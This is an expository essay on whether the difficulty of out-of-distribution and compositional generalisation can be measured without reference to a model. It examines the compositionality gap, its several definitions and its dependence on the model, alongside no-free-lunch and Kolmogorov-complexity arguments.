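# Measuring how hard out-of-distribution generalisation is without reference to a model, and whether a compositionality gap can rank tasks fairly

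## Distribution shift, composition and what a difficulty measure should do

In machine learning, out-of-distribution generalisation means doing well on data that differ systematically from the data a system learned from. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a recommender system that learns from users in the United States and then has to serve people in other countries, whose tastes may differ a lot. Researchers design tests to imitate such situations, and some turn out much harder than others. It is not obvious whether that difficulty depends on the test alone or also on the system being tested.

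A distribution shift occurs when training and test data come from different probability distributions, P_tr(X, Y) and P_te(X, Y), over inputs X and correct outputs Y. Since p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x), a shift can change which inputs appear, which output is correct for a given input, or both. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard name covariate shift for the case where only the inputs change. Tests of recombination usually involve covariate shift, because the correct name for a red square, for example, is the same in training and test data.

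Researchers produce a shift on purpose by dividing a dataset into a training set and a test set by some rule rather than at random, and this division is called a split. A split tests a learner, which is an architecture together with its training procedure and any earlier training. A model is what the learner produces from the data. The same architecture with and without pretraining therefore counts as two learners.

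Many splits rest on the idea that examples consist of parts. A primitive is a basic part, such as a word, a colour or an operation, and a combination is two or more primitives put together in a particular structure. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (van Zee, 2020), a Google Research post, calls them atoms and compounds. Compositional generalisation means correctly handling new combinations whose primitives each occurred in training.

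### A grid of colours and shapes

In an example task, a model sees a picture of one figure and must name its colour and shape. There are three colours and three shapes. Training covers six of the nine combinations, and the test covers the three on the diagonal of the colour-by-shape grid.

| | square | circle | triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | test | train | train |
| green | train | test | train |
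| blue | train | train | test |

If every cell has the same number of pictures, each colour and each shape makes up a third of the training set and a third of the test set. The primitives are therefore equally common in the two sets, but no combination appears in both.

The six training cells do not determine the answers in the other three. If a learner may put any of the nine names in each empty cell, there are 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 ways to fill them. All of them fit the training data, but only one is correct in all three cells. Whatever makes a learner prefer some fillings over others is its inductive bias. *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (Boopathy, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines the term about as broadly and refers to the No Free Lunch theorem, by which no learning algorithm can do well on every task. A learner that stores each combination as an unrelated whole has no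 basis for choosing the correct filling. A learner that names colour and shape independently can only choose the correct one, because training included every colour and every shape.

Networks can have the useful kind of bias to a greater or lesser degree. Suppose a network turns each picture into a vector, and that vector is always the sum of a colour part and a shape part. Then

red square = red triangle + green square − green triangle,

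and all three terms on the right come from training cells. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, proved the general version: given this additive structure, and enough independence among the parts, two training combinations per value suffice for a simple classifier to get every unseen combination right.

They also ran this grid, with three values per attribute and two training combinations for each value, on ResNet-50, a standard image network that they trained from scratch. It scored near 100% on the combinations it had seen. On the others, accuracy fell by only 3% for the orientation of figures in one dataset, but by about 78% for the digit in a dataset of coloured digits, to roughly 22%, which is worse than guessing among three. A likely reason is that each colour in training came with only two of the three digits, so a model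 that uses colour as a clue will rule out the right answer. These results don't show what current systems can do, and the larger pretrained models in the same study did better, though not perfectly. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026), a follow-up on large vision models such as CLIP and DINO, found that the additive structure was partly present and that more of it was associated with greater success on unseen combinations.

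### The axes of shift

The diagonal of the grid tests one axis of shift, new combinations. *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (Sinha, Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2024) describes the same shift with an example in which a model that has learned "red" and "car" separately should be able to handle "red car".

Other axes need a slightly richer task, in which each picture holds two figures and the model writes a caption. If the training captions attach a colour word only to the first figure ("a red circle beside a square") and a test caption attaches one to the second ("a square beside a red circle"), the test caption puts familiar words in a new structure. The border between new structures and new combinations depends partly on how researchers choose to classify cases. COGS, a test in which models translate English sentences into logical forms, includes familiar modified phrases in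 grammatical roles they did not have in training, and Sinha and colleagues classify these cases as new combinations. Hupkes and colleagues use "structural generalisation" in another sense, to mean handling grammatical forms regardless of their meaning.

Greater length is easier to recognise, as when training has rows of one or two figures and the test has rows of five. Greater depth means more nesting. For example, each training caption contains one relation, while a test caption nests two, as in "the square beside the circle above the triangle".

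Lastly, the test may contain a new primitive, say a yellow square. Nothing in the grid could teach a learner the word "yellow", so test designers usually make the task easier. van Zee describes splits in which a verb such as "jump" appears very rarely in training and very often in the test. Another option is to describe the new part in terms of old ones. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, removed all materials containing one chemical element from the training data and then tested on those materials. Models that receive an element as a set of attributes, such as its electronegativity and its place in the periodic table, can relate a missing element to similar ones they know, but an arbitrary label gives them no information for doing this.

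### Distance, hardness and failure

Someone who calls a test "very out-of-distribution" may mean that its data lie far from the training data, that the task is hard in itself, or just that some model did badly. A test can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. If the grid's red, green and blue were replaced with three nearly identical reds, a model might score 60% on fresh pictures of the training combinations and 58% on the diagonal. With the ordinary colours, it might score 99% and 70%. The split is the same, but the generalisation gap, which is accuracy on familiar data minus accuracy on shifted data, is 2 points with the three reds and 29 points with the ordinary colours. The three reds still give the lower score on the diagonal, mostly because they are hard to tell apart even in familiar combinations.

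Li, Rubungo and colleagues checked over 700 tasks that each left a whole category of materials out of training, and found that most were not hard, although materials scientists often assume they are. On one large database, their graph neural network reached an R² above 0.95 (1 is perfect) in 85% of the tasks that left out one element. They distinguish between data that differ from the training set in some statistic and data that lie outside the region the training set occupies in a model's representation of materials. When structures with five or more elements were held out, 92% of them still fell inside that region. When oxygen compounds were held out, 87% fell outside, and there R² was close to zero. In several settings of *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar materials, the held-out crystals of high symmetry even lay closer to the centre of the training data than a random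 sample of familiar crystals did.

Image benchmarks provide an example of the opposite mistake, inferring distance from failure. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of photographs distorted in ways meant to be unfamiliar even to models trained on web-scale data. The paper cites models' lower accuracy on this set as part of its evidence that the set lies farther from such data than an older one, ImageNet-C. Lower accuracy is weak evidence of distance here, because some of the distortions destroy information, and the team tuned their strength until either people or a contemporary model fell to chance at the highest level. A picture in which nobody can make out the dog would stay hard even after training on a million similar pictures. The paper's better evidence is a distance between the statistics of image features, about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C, though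 even that distance depends on which network extracts the features.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) splits the drop in a model's performance on new data into three parts. In one example, a model that predicts employment from census data is 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. The method builds a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs common in both places, and compares the model's errors in three steps. Moving from the training inputs to S shows how much of the drop comes from familiar but harder cases becoming more frequent. Staying on S and replacing the West Virginia outcomes with the Maryland ones shows how much comes from a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. Moving from S to the Maryland inputs shows how much comes from kinds of people who were rare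 or absent in training.

This stops working on the colour-and-shape grid. If examples are described by their combination of colour and shape, no input occurs in both sets, so S does not exist. If they are described by colour alone, the two sets look identical and the entire drop is assigned to the middle step. How much of a failure counts as novelty therefore depends on how one describes the examples. All three parts also measure one model's errors, as does the compositionality gap, the share of composed questions a model gets wrong among those whose sub-questions it gets right.

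### What a measure would be for

One use of a difficulty measure is to compare benchmarks. Van Zee lists splits by length, by sentence pattern and by held-out primitive, and says that each is useful but that it is hard to tell which tests composition best. A score on one does not translate into a score on another. The average score on a single benchmark can also hide a substantial improvement. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) treats a benchmark as a distribution of questions over levels of difficulty, and points out that this can happen when many questions are easy or none are of medium difficulty.

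A more pressing use of a difficulty measure is to tell a better model from an easier test. CLIP, which was trained on web-scale data, does much better on the classic shifted image sets than models trained on the curated ImageNet collection. CLIP may be more robust, or, as Li, Klein and colleagues argue, it may have seen the test distortions in training, since blur, noise and compression artefacts are common on the web. In a similar dispute in materials science, some researchers took success on structures with five or more elements as an emergent ability of large neural networks, until others showed that simple decision-tree methods could do the same.

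People who deploy systems want to know in advance where a system may fail. Yu and colleagues describe the aim as finding the safe and risky regions of input for a given model. Labels for new data are often expensive, so *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods that predict a model's accuracy on shifted data from unlabelled examples. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates each question on 18 scales of demand, such as logical reasoning or domain knowledge, and rates each model's abilities on the same scales. In the paper's illustration, a model with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) should fail a question with demands (0, 4, 1, 0), because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2.

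### Three senses of "model-independent"

A difficulty measure derived from one model is awkward for most of these purposes, because the same numbers would then describe both the test and the model being tested. This is why people want a model-independent measure, but the term has at least three different meanings.

A data-only measure is a score computed from the training and test data without running any model. The simplest kind counts changes, so a red square is one change away from four of the training combinations in the grid. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) applied such a count to small image generators trained on colours, shapes and sizes. The generators learned to produce combinations one change from the training set earlier than combinations two changes away. Compound divergence is a more elaborate data-only measure, which scores from 0 to 1 how much the distribution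 of combinations differs between the training and test sets. Such measures can show that one split departs further from its training data than another, but experiments are needed to show that it is also harder. They also require a decision about what the primitives are, and access to the training data, which Hupkes and colleagues note is often missing for large language models.

A pooled measure estimates difficulty from the combined results of many models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this approach to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one numerical scale. No single model determines the result, but the collection does, and Zhou and colleagues object that such estimates depend strongly on which systems and benchmarks are included. Ho and colleagues also suspect that their estimates of difficulty are too high for the newest benchmarks, on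 which few models yet do well. Such a measure supports the conclusion that one test has been harder than another for models like those included.

A universal ordering would rank tasks by difficulty for every possible learner, including systems that nobody has built yet. A single learner that reverses the order refutes it. Let task A be the diagonal of the grid, and let task B be rows of five familiar figures after training on shorter rows. A learner that reads colour and shape separately but can never name more than two figures passes A and fails B. A learner that stores whole figures but reads a row of any length one figure at a time fails A and passes B. Some researchers do not seek a universal ordering. For example, *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) defines the difficulty of a dataset only relative to a stated family of models.

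Whichever sense of difficulty its author intends, a proposed measure needs to be checked against how models actually perform, usually with a rank correlation. A rank correlation measures how well two orderings of the same items agree, from 1 for the same order, through about 0 for unrelated orders, to −1 for an exact reversal. Spearman's version, the most common, replaces each value with its rank, so a difficulty measure can score 1 even if its numbers are far off, as long as it orders the items correctly. Li, Rubungo and colleagues used it to test whether a shortage of training data explained why some left-out elements were so hard. They found a correlation of −0.2 between training-set size and performance, and dropped the explanation.

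## The compositionality gap as measured on one model

When a language model gets a two-step question wrong, it may lack one of the facts, or it may have both and fail to combine them. Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced the compositionality gap in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* to tell these cases apart. They asked a model each full question and, separately, the sub-questions it depends on. The gap is the share of full questions the model gets wrong, among those whose sub-questions it gets right. A model that always combined the facts it had would have a gap of 0%, even if it had very few.

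The main dataset, Compositional Celebrities, has about 8,600 questions in 17 categories. A typical question asks for the calling code of the birthplace of the painter Frida Kahlo. Answering it takes two steps, or hops: Kahlo was born in Mexico, and Mexico's calling code is +52. Both facts appear often in text, but few people have had a reason to write them together, so a model probably hasn't seen the answer to the full question.

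Press and colleagues tested several sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3. Larger versions answered more full questions and more sub-questions, but accuracy on the sub-questions rose faster, and the gap stayed at roughly 40% across sizes. The davinci-002 version answered about 45% of the full questions. Its accuracy ranged from about 1% in one category (who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in a celebrity's year of birth) to about 85% in another (the internet domain of a celebrity's birthplace), although both have the same two-hop form. When it answered the sub-questions correctly, it also answered about 43% of the full questions where it was least sure of a sub-answer, and about 81% where it was most sure.

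Even in 2022, the gap depended on how a model was prompted. In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt contains worked examples and the model writes out its steps before answering. In self-ask, a variant that the paper introduced, the model writes follow-up questions to itself and answers them before answering the original one. On Bamboogle, a set of 125 hand-written two-hop questions, davinci-002 scored 17.6% when it answered directly, 46.4% with chain of thought and 57.6% with self-ask. Writing out the steps also narrowed the gap on Compositional Celebrities, and sometimes closed it.

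### Newer tests of two-hop questions

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, used bare input-output pairs instead of English questions. A prompt might list ten book titles, each with its author's year of birth, and then give an eleventh title. The 18 tasks included chains of facts, arithmetic (add 100, then double) and word puzzles (find the opposite, then translate it into Spanish). Depending on the task, a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters failed on 20% to 100% of the examples whose individual steps it got right.

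On four of these tasks, the gap fell from 72% to 39% between the smallest and largest Llama 3 models (1 billion and 405 billion parameters), and from 74% to 49% across sizes of the OLMo 2 family. Size helped more than it had with GPT-3, although the 405-billion-parameter Llama did no better than the 70-billion one. Models trained to reason at length before answering had smaller gaps than ordinary models of the same generation (31% against 41% for two DeepSeek models, and 18% against 49% for two OpenAI models). Part of the gap probably came from the prompt format, since a model had to work out the task from ten pairs alone. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added a short instruction to each prompt, the gap fell more steeply with size, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama came much closer to closing it.

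The gap differs on other material. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports failure rates of up to 18% on two-hop questions across languages when the model had answered the sub-questions correctly. In *When Capabilities Fail to Compose* (2026), models that take audio input had to find the right segment of a recording, recover a question from it and answer that question. Asking them to follow these steps explicitly improved factual answers in all four models, by 2 to 15 points, but made arithmetic answers worse in two of them. One model seemed to gain 42 points in arithmetic, mostly because it put its answers in the required tags more often. When another language model read the answers instead, its accuracy hardly changed.

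Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) object in *Composition Collapse* that one correct answer to a sub-question doesn't show that a model reliably knows the fact. Their double-gate protocol counts a full question only if the model passes two tests. It must answer correctly and consistently about every fact in the question when the wording changes, and it must answer every sub-question correctly when asked separately. They define residual composition failure as the share of these full questions that the model gets wrong.

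They applied the protocol to models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, using 390 questions about the dates of historical events. Each question combines 2 to 11 facts, for example by asking the model to rank events by date or to say which happened after a given event. Three models that had only been pretrained gave stable answers for under 15% of the facts. Fewer than five questions at any length therefore passed the gates, so the protocol gives no usable score for such models.

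Among models with further training, three had nearly equal stability, between 87.7% and 89.9%. Yet on the simplest questions, which involve two events more than 50 years apart, Qwen3-8B failed on 0 of 17 (0%), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3 of 25 (12%) and DeepHermes-3 on 9 of 19 (47%). Even with so few questions, the difference between Qwen3-8B and DeepHermes-3 is unlikely to be due to chance. Guessing between two possible answers would fail about half the time, so DeepHermes-3's 47% looks like a near-total failure to use dates that it could state reliably.

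### One name for several quantities

Press and colleagues divide a model's composition failures by the number of questions whose sub-questions it got right. Other work uses the same name for a different fraction, which can change the order of two tasks. Suppose a model tries 100 two-hop questions on each of two tasks:

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 | 100 |
| Both hops right | 80 | 20 |
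| Both hops right, full question right | 60 | 10 |
| Both hops right, full question wrong | 20 | 10 |
| Conditional gap | 20/80 = 25% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Joint gap | 20/100 = 20% | 10/100 = 10% |

Task B looks twice as hard to compose as task A by the original, conditional gap, but half as hard by the joint gap. The joint gap equals the conditional gap multiplied by the share of questions with both hops right, so it shrinks when a model lacks the facts and would be zero for a model that knew nothing. The conditional gap avoids this but is often calculated from few questions. Task B has 10 failures out of 20, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 73%. This overlaps the interval for task A, which is about 16% to 36%.

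Both fractions occur in the literature, sometimes in the same paper. Khandelwal and Pavlick define the gap in words as a joint share, but the percentages they plot by model size are conditional. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, report joint shares. They had a strong language model split each of 354 mathematics problems into intermediate steps, or milestones. A problem counts towards the composition gap if a model can solve every milestone separately but never solves the whole problem, despite eight attempts without help, eight with the list of milestones, and eight with the milestones and their answers. The joint share was between 33% and 48% for all six models tested, the largest of which had 671 billion parameters.

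Their data contain a real reversal, but between models rather than tasks. When the milestone test had a tight limit on answer length, Qwen3-8B-Base passed it on 303 problems and fell into the gap on 173 of them, while Llama-3.3-70B passed on 261 and fell into the gap on 164. Qwen's gap is larger as a share of all 354 problems (49% against 46%), but Llama's is larger as a share of the problems whose milestones each model could solve (63% against 57%). With a more generous limit, each model has 171 problems in the gap, but their gaps as shares of the problems whose milestones they could solve still differ by 8 percentage points.

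Another version of the gap is the share of questions with both steps right minus the share of full questions right. *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses it for questions that combine everyday knowledge with one piece of arithmetic. One example lists the tools in a garage and asks how many belong in a cabinet for electrical equipment. On average, 16 representative models got both steps right on 80% of the questions and the full question right on 51%, a gap of 29 points. Both steps were right in about three-quarters of the failures on full questions. These averages imply a joint gap of roughly 37% and a conditional gap of roughly 46% on the same answers.

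The difference is smaller than the conditional gap because models sometimes get the full question right after failing one of its steps, and these successes offset composition failures. On Bamboogle, Alazraki and colleagues found that models got both steps right on 53% of questions and the full question right on 52%, a gap they call negligible. They also report that models had failed at least one step in over 80% of the full questions they got wrong. If models had got both steps right in just under a fifth of those questions, about 9% of all questions were composition failures, which gives a conditional gap of around 17%. The difference can even be negative. Human volunteers got both steps right on 79% of the AgentCoMa questions and the full question right on 83%, perhaps because different people answered the full questions and the steps.

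Some researchers use the name for tests that have no sub-questions. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested models that control a robot arm from camera images and instructions. They changed one or two things about the scene, such as the lighting and the camera position, and asked whether two changes together did more damage than one would expect from each alone. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with no change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one change each, s₁₁ the rate with both, and T the sum of all four. Their gap is the covariance between the two changes among successful attempts, when each condition gets equally many attempts. It simplifies to

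Δ = (s₁₁ s₀₀ − s₁₀ s₀₁) / T².

If the robot succeeds 90% of the time without changes, 60% with either change and 40% with both, Δ is zero, because 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.6 × 0.6. If success with both changes is only 20%, Δ is about −0.034. Fei and colleagues found consistently negative values across pairs of six kinds of change, but for only one model. The denominator includes success rates from all four conditions, so the score isn't restricted to cases where the model can handle each change separately. A robot that always fails under a single change can't have a negative Δ, however badly it does with both.

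Ingram and Merritt (2025), in *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning*, measure the gap as a share of tasks. They fine-tuned a very small network (1.7 million parameters) on 302 puzzles whose answers are grids of coloured cells. On 210 of the puzzles (69.5%), the network coloured over 80% of the cells correctly but got fewer than 10% of the whole grids right. They take this as evidence that the network learns local patterns and can't combine them. But a cell is not a sub-question, and small errors accumulate. A network that gets 97% of cells right, with errors spread at random, would complete a 10-by-10 grid without error only about 5% of the time. It would fit their definition without any special difficulty combining parts.

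Berlot-Attwell, Carrell and colleagues measure a related quantity, the systematicity gap, in *Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA*. They removed one pair of attributes, such as rubber and cylinder, from the images and questions used in training. The systematicity gap is accuracy on questions about the unseen pair minus accuracy on questions about seen pairs, which is the generalisation gap with its sign reversed. The two accuracies come from different questions, and the gap doesn't account for whether the model recognises rubber and cylinders separately. The experiments used older models, some trained from scratch. After plenty of training, accuracy averaged 5 to 6 points lower on the unseen pair, but the difference was close to zero when the two attributes had at least 16 possible combinations between them.

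### Why the score belongs to a model

Even with one agreed definition, the conditional gap compares tasks only on questions whose hops the model knows, so the questions differ from model to model. Suppose a task has 60 questions about famous people and 40 about obscure ones. Two models compose equally well, each getting 90% of the famous questions and 50% of the obscure ones right when it knows both hops. The smaller model knows both hops only for the famous questions and fails on 6 of the 60, so its gap is 10%. The larger model knows both hops for all 100 and fails on 6 famous and 20 obscure ones. Its gap is 26%, which is higher only because it also knows the hops for the obscure questions.

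This may partly explain why the gap in GPT-3 stayed near 40%, since more questions counted for the larger versions than for the smaller ones. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which Llama 3 8B had the highest accuracy on composed multiple-choice questions, 54.5%, but a larger gap than smaller models. Comparisons between tasks have the same problem. In the table above, the 20 questions that count for task B might be its easiest or its hardest, and a model with different knowledge would be scored on different ones.

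One could keep only the questions whose parts every model knows, but that set would depend on which models took part. Wang and colleagues tested a related selection method. They had chosen their 354 problems because Qwen3-8B-Base failed them in eight attempts although it could solve the milestones. They repeated this selection within the set using each of the six models in turn, and ranked the other models by how often they showed this gap. The rankings mostly agreed whichever model was used for the selection. Their Kendall correlation, which compares how many pairs two rankings put in the same order with how many they put in opposite orders, averaged 0.80. The experiment didn't test whether the gap ranks tasks consistently, because it compared only models.

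Guessing can also create a gap where there is none. If every question and sub-question has a yes-or-no answer, a model might know both hops on 60 of 100 questions, compose all 60 correctly, and know nothing about the other 40. Among those 40, it will guess both sub-questions right about 10 times, and it will get about 5 of those 10 full questions wrong. Its measured gap is then 5 out of 70, or 7%, although it has never failed to combine two facts it knew.

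Unstable recall works in a similar way. Wang and colleagues count a milestone as solved if one of eight attempts succeeds. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt passes that test 83% of the time. When Yu and colleagues stopped requiring stable answers and checked only the sub-questions, the overall failure rate rose by 2.5 to 9.8 points, depending on the model. Between 15% and 44% of the questions that passed this looser check involved facts that the model couldn't state reliably. Most of the gap remained under the stricter test, but the correction varied enough between models to change the result of a close comparison.

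Any other cause of a wrong final answer, including a grading mistake, will look like a failure to compose. Yu and colleagues reviewed 251 apparent failures and attributed 28% to scoring or format. In the mathematics study, another language model reviewed the gap cases and flagged 22–29% of each model's cases as grading or format errors. Excluding these lowered the joint share from 33–48% to 24–37%. Of 18 cases that had seemed genuine, 5 turned out on closer inspection to have faulty reference answers. Some real failures remained. On one problem, a version of Qwen3-8B solved both milestones in all eight attempts, but failed all eight attempts at the whole problem even when given the milestone answers. A different model, given the same answers, solved the problem in six of eight attempts.

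Finally, the result depends on how each problem is divided into sub-questions. When a second language model wrote these milestones, Wang and colleagues' classification of failures stayed the same for only 22 of 39 problems. The second set had more milestones, and a problem counts only if the model being tested solves all of them. Finer steps therefore make it harder for a problem to count, even though neither the problem nor the model being tested has changed.

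A model may not use the chosen steps either. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for traces of the intermediate answer inside Llama 3 3B on examples it had answered correctly. When the task was to give a word's opposite in Spanish, the English opposite showed up clearly before the translation. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, they found no sign of the director, so the model may go directly from the film to the year. If so, asking it to name the director tests a fact it doesn't need for the full question. The problem is even clearer for questions that join conditions with "and". *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* reports that models did better on such questions than on their parts. If a question asks which capital lies on the Danube and in Hungary, the second condition is enough to answer it, whereas a sub-question about the Danube alone has several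 possible answers.

### What conditioning does remove

The best reply to these objections is that plain accuracy counts both missing knowledge and failures of composition, while the conditional gap excludes the first. If a model fails a question because it never learned where Kahlo was born, the failure is little evidence about composition, so the question is left out. Researchers who control what a model knows in experiments still find failures of composition.

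Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small network from scratch on invented facts, so it had no other knowledge. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some of the facts appeared in two-hop examples. The network learned to answer new two-hop questions when the second fact had appeared in two-hop training examples, but accuracy stayed near chance when that fact had appeared only on its own. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), larger pretrained models, including GPT-4o, learned invented facts through fine-tuning and could recall them perfectly. They answered two-hop questions at chance level when they had to answer immediately, but did well when they could write out the steps.

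The problem also doesn't depend on invented facts or fine-tuning. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on people's years of birth after general pretraining. Every model recalled a single year of birth at least 99% of the time. When a question required one further hop to reach the person, most models were close to random guessing, and only the largest, with 8 billion parameters, reached about 50%. Missing knowledge can't explain these results. The reply is right that the gap can reveal a failure that can't be seen from plain accuracy.

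The compositionality gap is less successful as a measure of task difficulty. Passing the sub-questions shows that a model can produce each fact when asked directly, but using a fact inside a longer computation can be a separate skill. Zhang and colleagues traced the failure in their small network to its upper layers, which had learned to output a fact without learning to use it as the second step. A network that ran the same layers twice did much better on the same test. The facts and questions hadn't changed, so the original failure rate depended on the architecture as much as on the task.

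Training has a similar effect. Yu and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which failed on about 70% of the four-fact questions that passed both gates. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers reduced the failure rate to 24.5%. Fine-tuning the original model on the same data instead lowered the rate to 63.8% when the examples contained only answers, and raised it to 76.9% when they also contained reasoning. All the models could reliably state between 85% and 89% of the facts, so differences in knowledge explain almost none of this variation.

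The order of tasks by difficulty can also reverse when the same trained network is allowed to reason at length before answering. Without extended reasoning, Qwen3-8B failed on 24 of the 26 questions about ranking events that passed both gates (92%), and on 13 of the 22 that asked which events came after a given one (59%), by the published counts. With extended reasoning, it failed on 4% of the ranking questions and 53% of the others.

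## Whether difficulty can be defined without a learner

The compositionality gap describes a model because researchers compute it from the model's answers. A score that described only the task would have to come from something else, such as the data or the rule behind them. A short argument seems to show that no such score could give a universal ordering:

1. Training data do not settle the right answers for inputs outside them.
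2. For any task, some possible learner has an inductive bias that leads it to the right answers anyway.
3. Any task is therefore easy for some learner, so of any two tasks, either can be the easier one.

### Why no ranking holds for every learner

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the classic illustration of the first premise in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A thing is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The two hypotheses disagree only about emeralds not examined before that date.

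Goodman argued that "grue" seems artificial, with a date in its definition, only because we start with the words "green" and "blue". Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" is the artificial word, because it means grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise.

The same trick works on the grid of colours and shapes. We can define new colours that match the ordinary ones in the six training cells but rotate on the diagonal. There, a red figure counts as new-blue, a green one as new-red and a blue one as new-green. A learner that represents figures using these new colours will learn that new-blue things are called "blue", and will then call the red square a blue square, which is consistent with all its training data.

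The second premise needs little proof, since one can always write a program that recognises a task's training data and then gives the right answers, whatever they are. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996 is a stronger result. It shows that every learner has the same accuracy on unseen examples when averaged over all possible tasks, which is 50% if there are two possible labels (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023, *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*).

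This is easy to check on the grid, where any of the 729 ways to fill the three empty cells could be correct. Whichever filling a learner chooses, it gets all three cells right on 1 of these 729 possible tasks, two right on 24, one right on 192 and none right on 512. On average, it gets one cell in nine right, the same as guessing.

For ranking tasks, it is more useful to hold the task fixed and vary how the cells are filled. For any of the 729 tasks, one way of filling the cells gets all three right, 24 get two right, 192 get one right and 512 get none. The counts are the same for every task, so the task with the ordinary names and the task with the rotated colours are equally hard on average over all possible learners.

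A few rankings hold for every learner. If one test is the whole diagonal and another is the red square alone, any learner that gets the first completely right also gets the second right. But this kind of ranking holds only between a test and a part of it. Random labels don't help much either. If a coin flip decides each label, no learner can average above 50%, but a bad enough learner will score below 50% on a task with no randomness.

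A more serious objection is that a learner with the answers built in hasn't learned anything. The objection is fair, but such learners may exist in practice, because a model's earlier training may have included the test material. Excluding them requires a limit on how much information a learner may start with. Most attempts to define difficulty without a learner try to measure this information.

### The appeal to simplicity

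Goldblum and colleagues argue that the no-free-lunch theorem's average over all possible tasks is irrelevant, because real tasks are not a random sample of possible ones. They make this precise with Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of data x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and K(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs y given x as input. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity, because a short loop can print them. Most strings have no such short program, and at most about one in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more.

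Real data can usually be compressed a great deal, and a trained network can do it. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 labels from ten equally common classes. Writing them out takes about 33,200 bits. If a network gives each correct label a probability of 90%, each label takes only 0.15 bits to record given the network, or about 1,500 bits for all of them. If the network itself can be compressed to 20,000 bits, the total is 21,500 bits instead of 33,200. With random labels, no network could achieve this except by luck. Goldblum and colleagues compressed labels this way for a range of tabular datasets and for the image sets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and could rule out with very high confidence that the labels were random.

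They then looked for the same preference in learners. GPT-3 gave much higher probability to number sequences that short formulas can generate, and its larger versions showed a stronger preference. Even language models with random weights showed it. In another experiment, they arranged tables of advertising-click and airline-delay data as images and trained vision networks on them. The tables have no spatial structure, yet the networks still generalised, and a bound based on their compressed size accounted for most of their performance.

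This is a good answer to the claim that every task needs its own specialised learner. It also weakens the third step of the argument, because nobody uses a learner that prefers rotated colours, even though such a learner is possible. But the resulting ranking holds only for learners that prefer simple hypotheses, not for every possible learner.

Simplicity also guarantees less on shifted tests than on ordinary ones. One bound that Goldblum and colleagues use applies only when the new data come from the same distribution as the training data. It implies, with 95% confidence, that a hypothesis fitted to 50,000 examples will have an error rate on new data at most 8 percentage points above its training error if its program takes 1,000 bits, and at most 26 points above if it takes 10,000 bits. The guarantee weakens as programs get longer, so the bound looks like a learner-free measure of difficulty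 for unshifted tests.

### Simple in which language?

The length of a program depends on the programming language. The standard reply is that this hardly matters, because any general-purpose language can run programs written in any other if one adds a translator. Changing the language therefore changes K, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data, by at most a constant c, however long the data are.

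The length of the shortest program can be used to compare a very simple rule with a very complex one, but not two rules of similar complexity, because it depends on the programming language. Suppose the shortest programs for two rules take 400 and 450 bits. In a language with a built-in command for the second rule, that rule might take only 10 bits while the first still takes about 400, which reverses their order. If changing the language can move each length by up to c in either direction, the ranking is guaranteed to hold only if the lengths differ by more than 2c. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues, 2026) explicitly makes the same assumption for its own definitions, that the differences are large enough for such overheads not to change a comparison.

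The constant c has no upper limit. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, gives the example of a string made by flipping a coin N times. In an ordinary language, the shortest program for the string is almost certainly about N bits long. In the same language with one extra command that prints this string, the program is a few bits long, so c is about N. Goodman's riddle recurs here, because a language with built-in commands for grue and bleen can make "all emeralds are grue" the shorter hypothesis.

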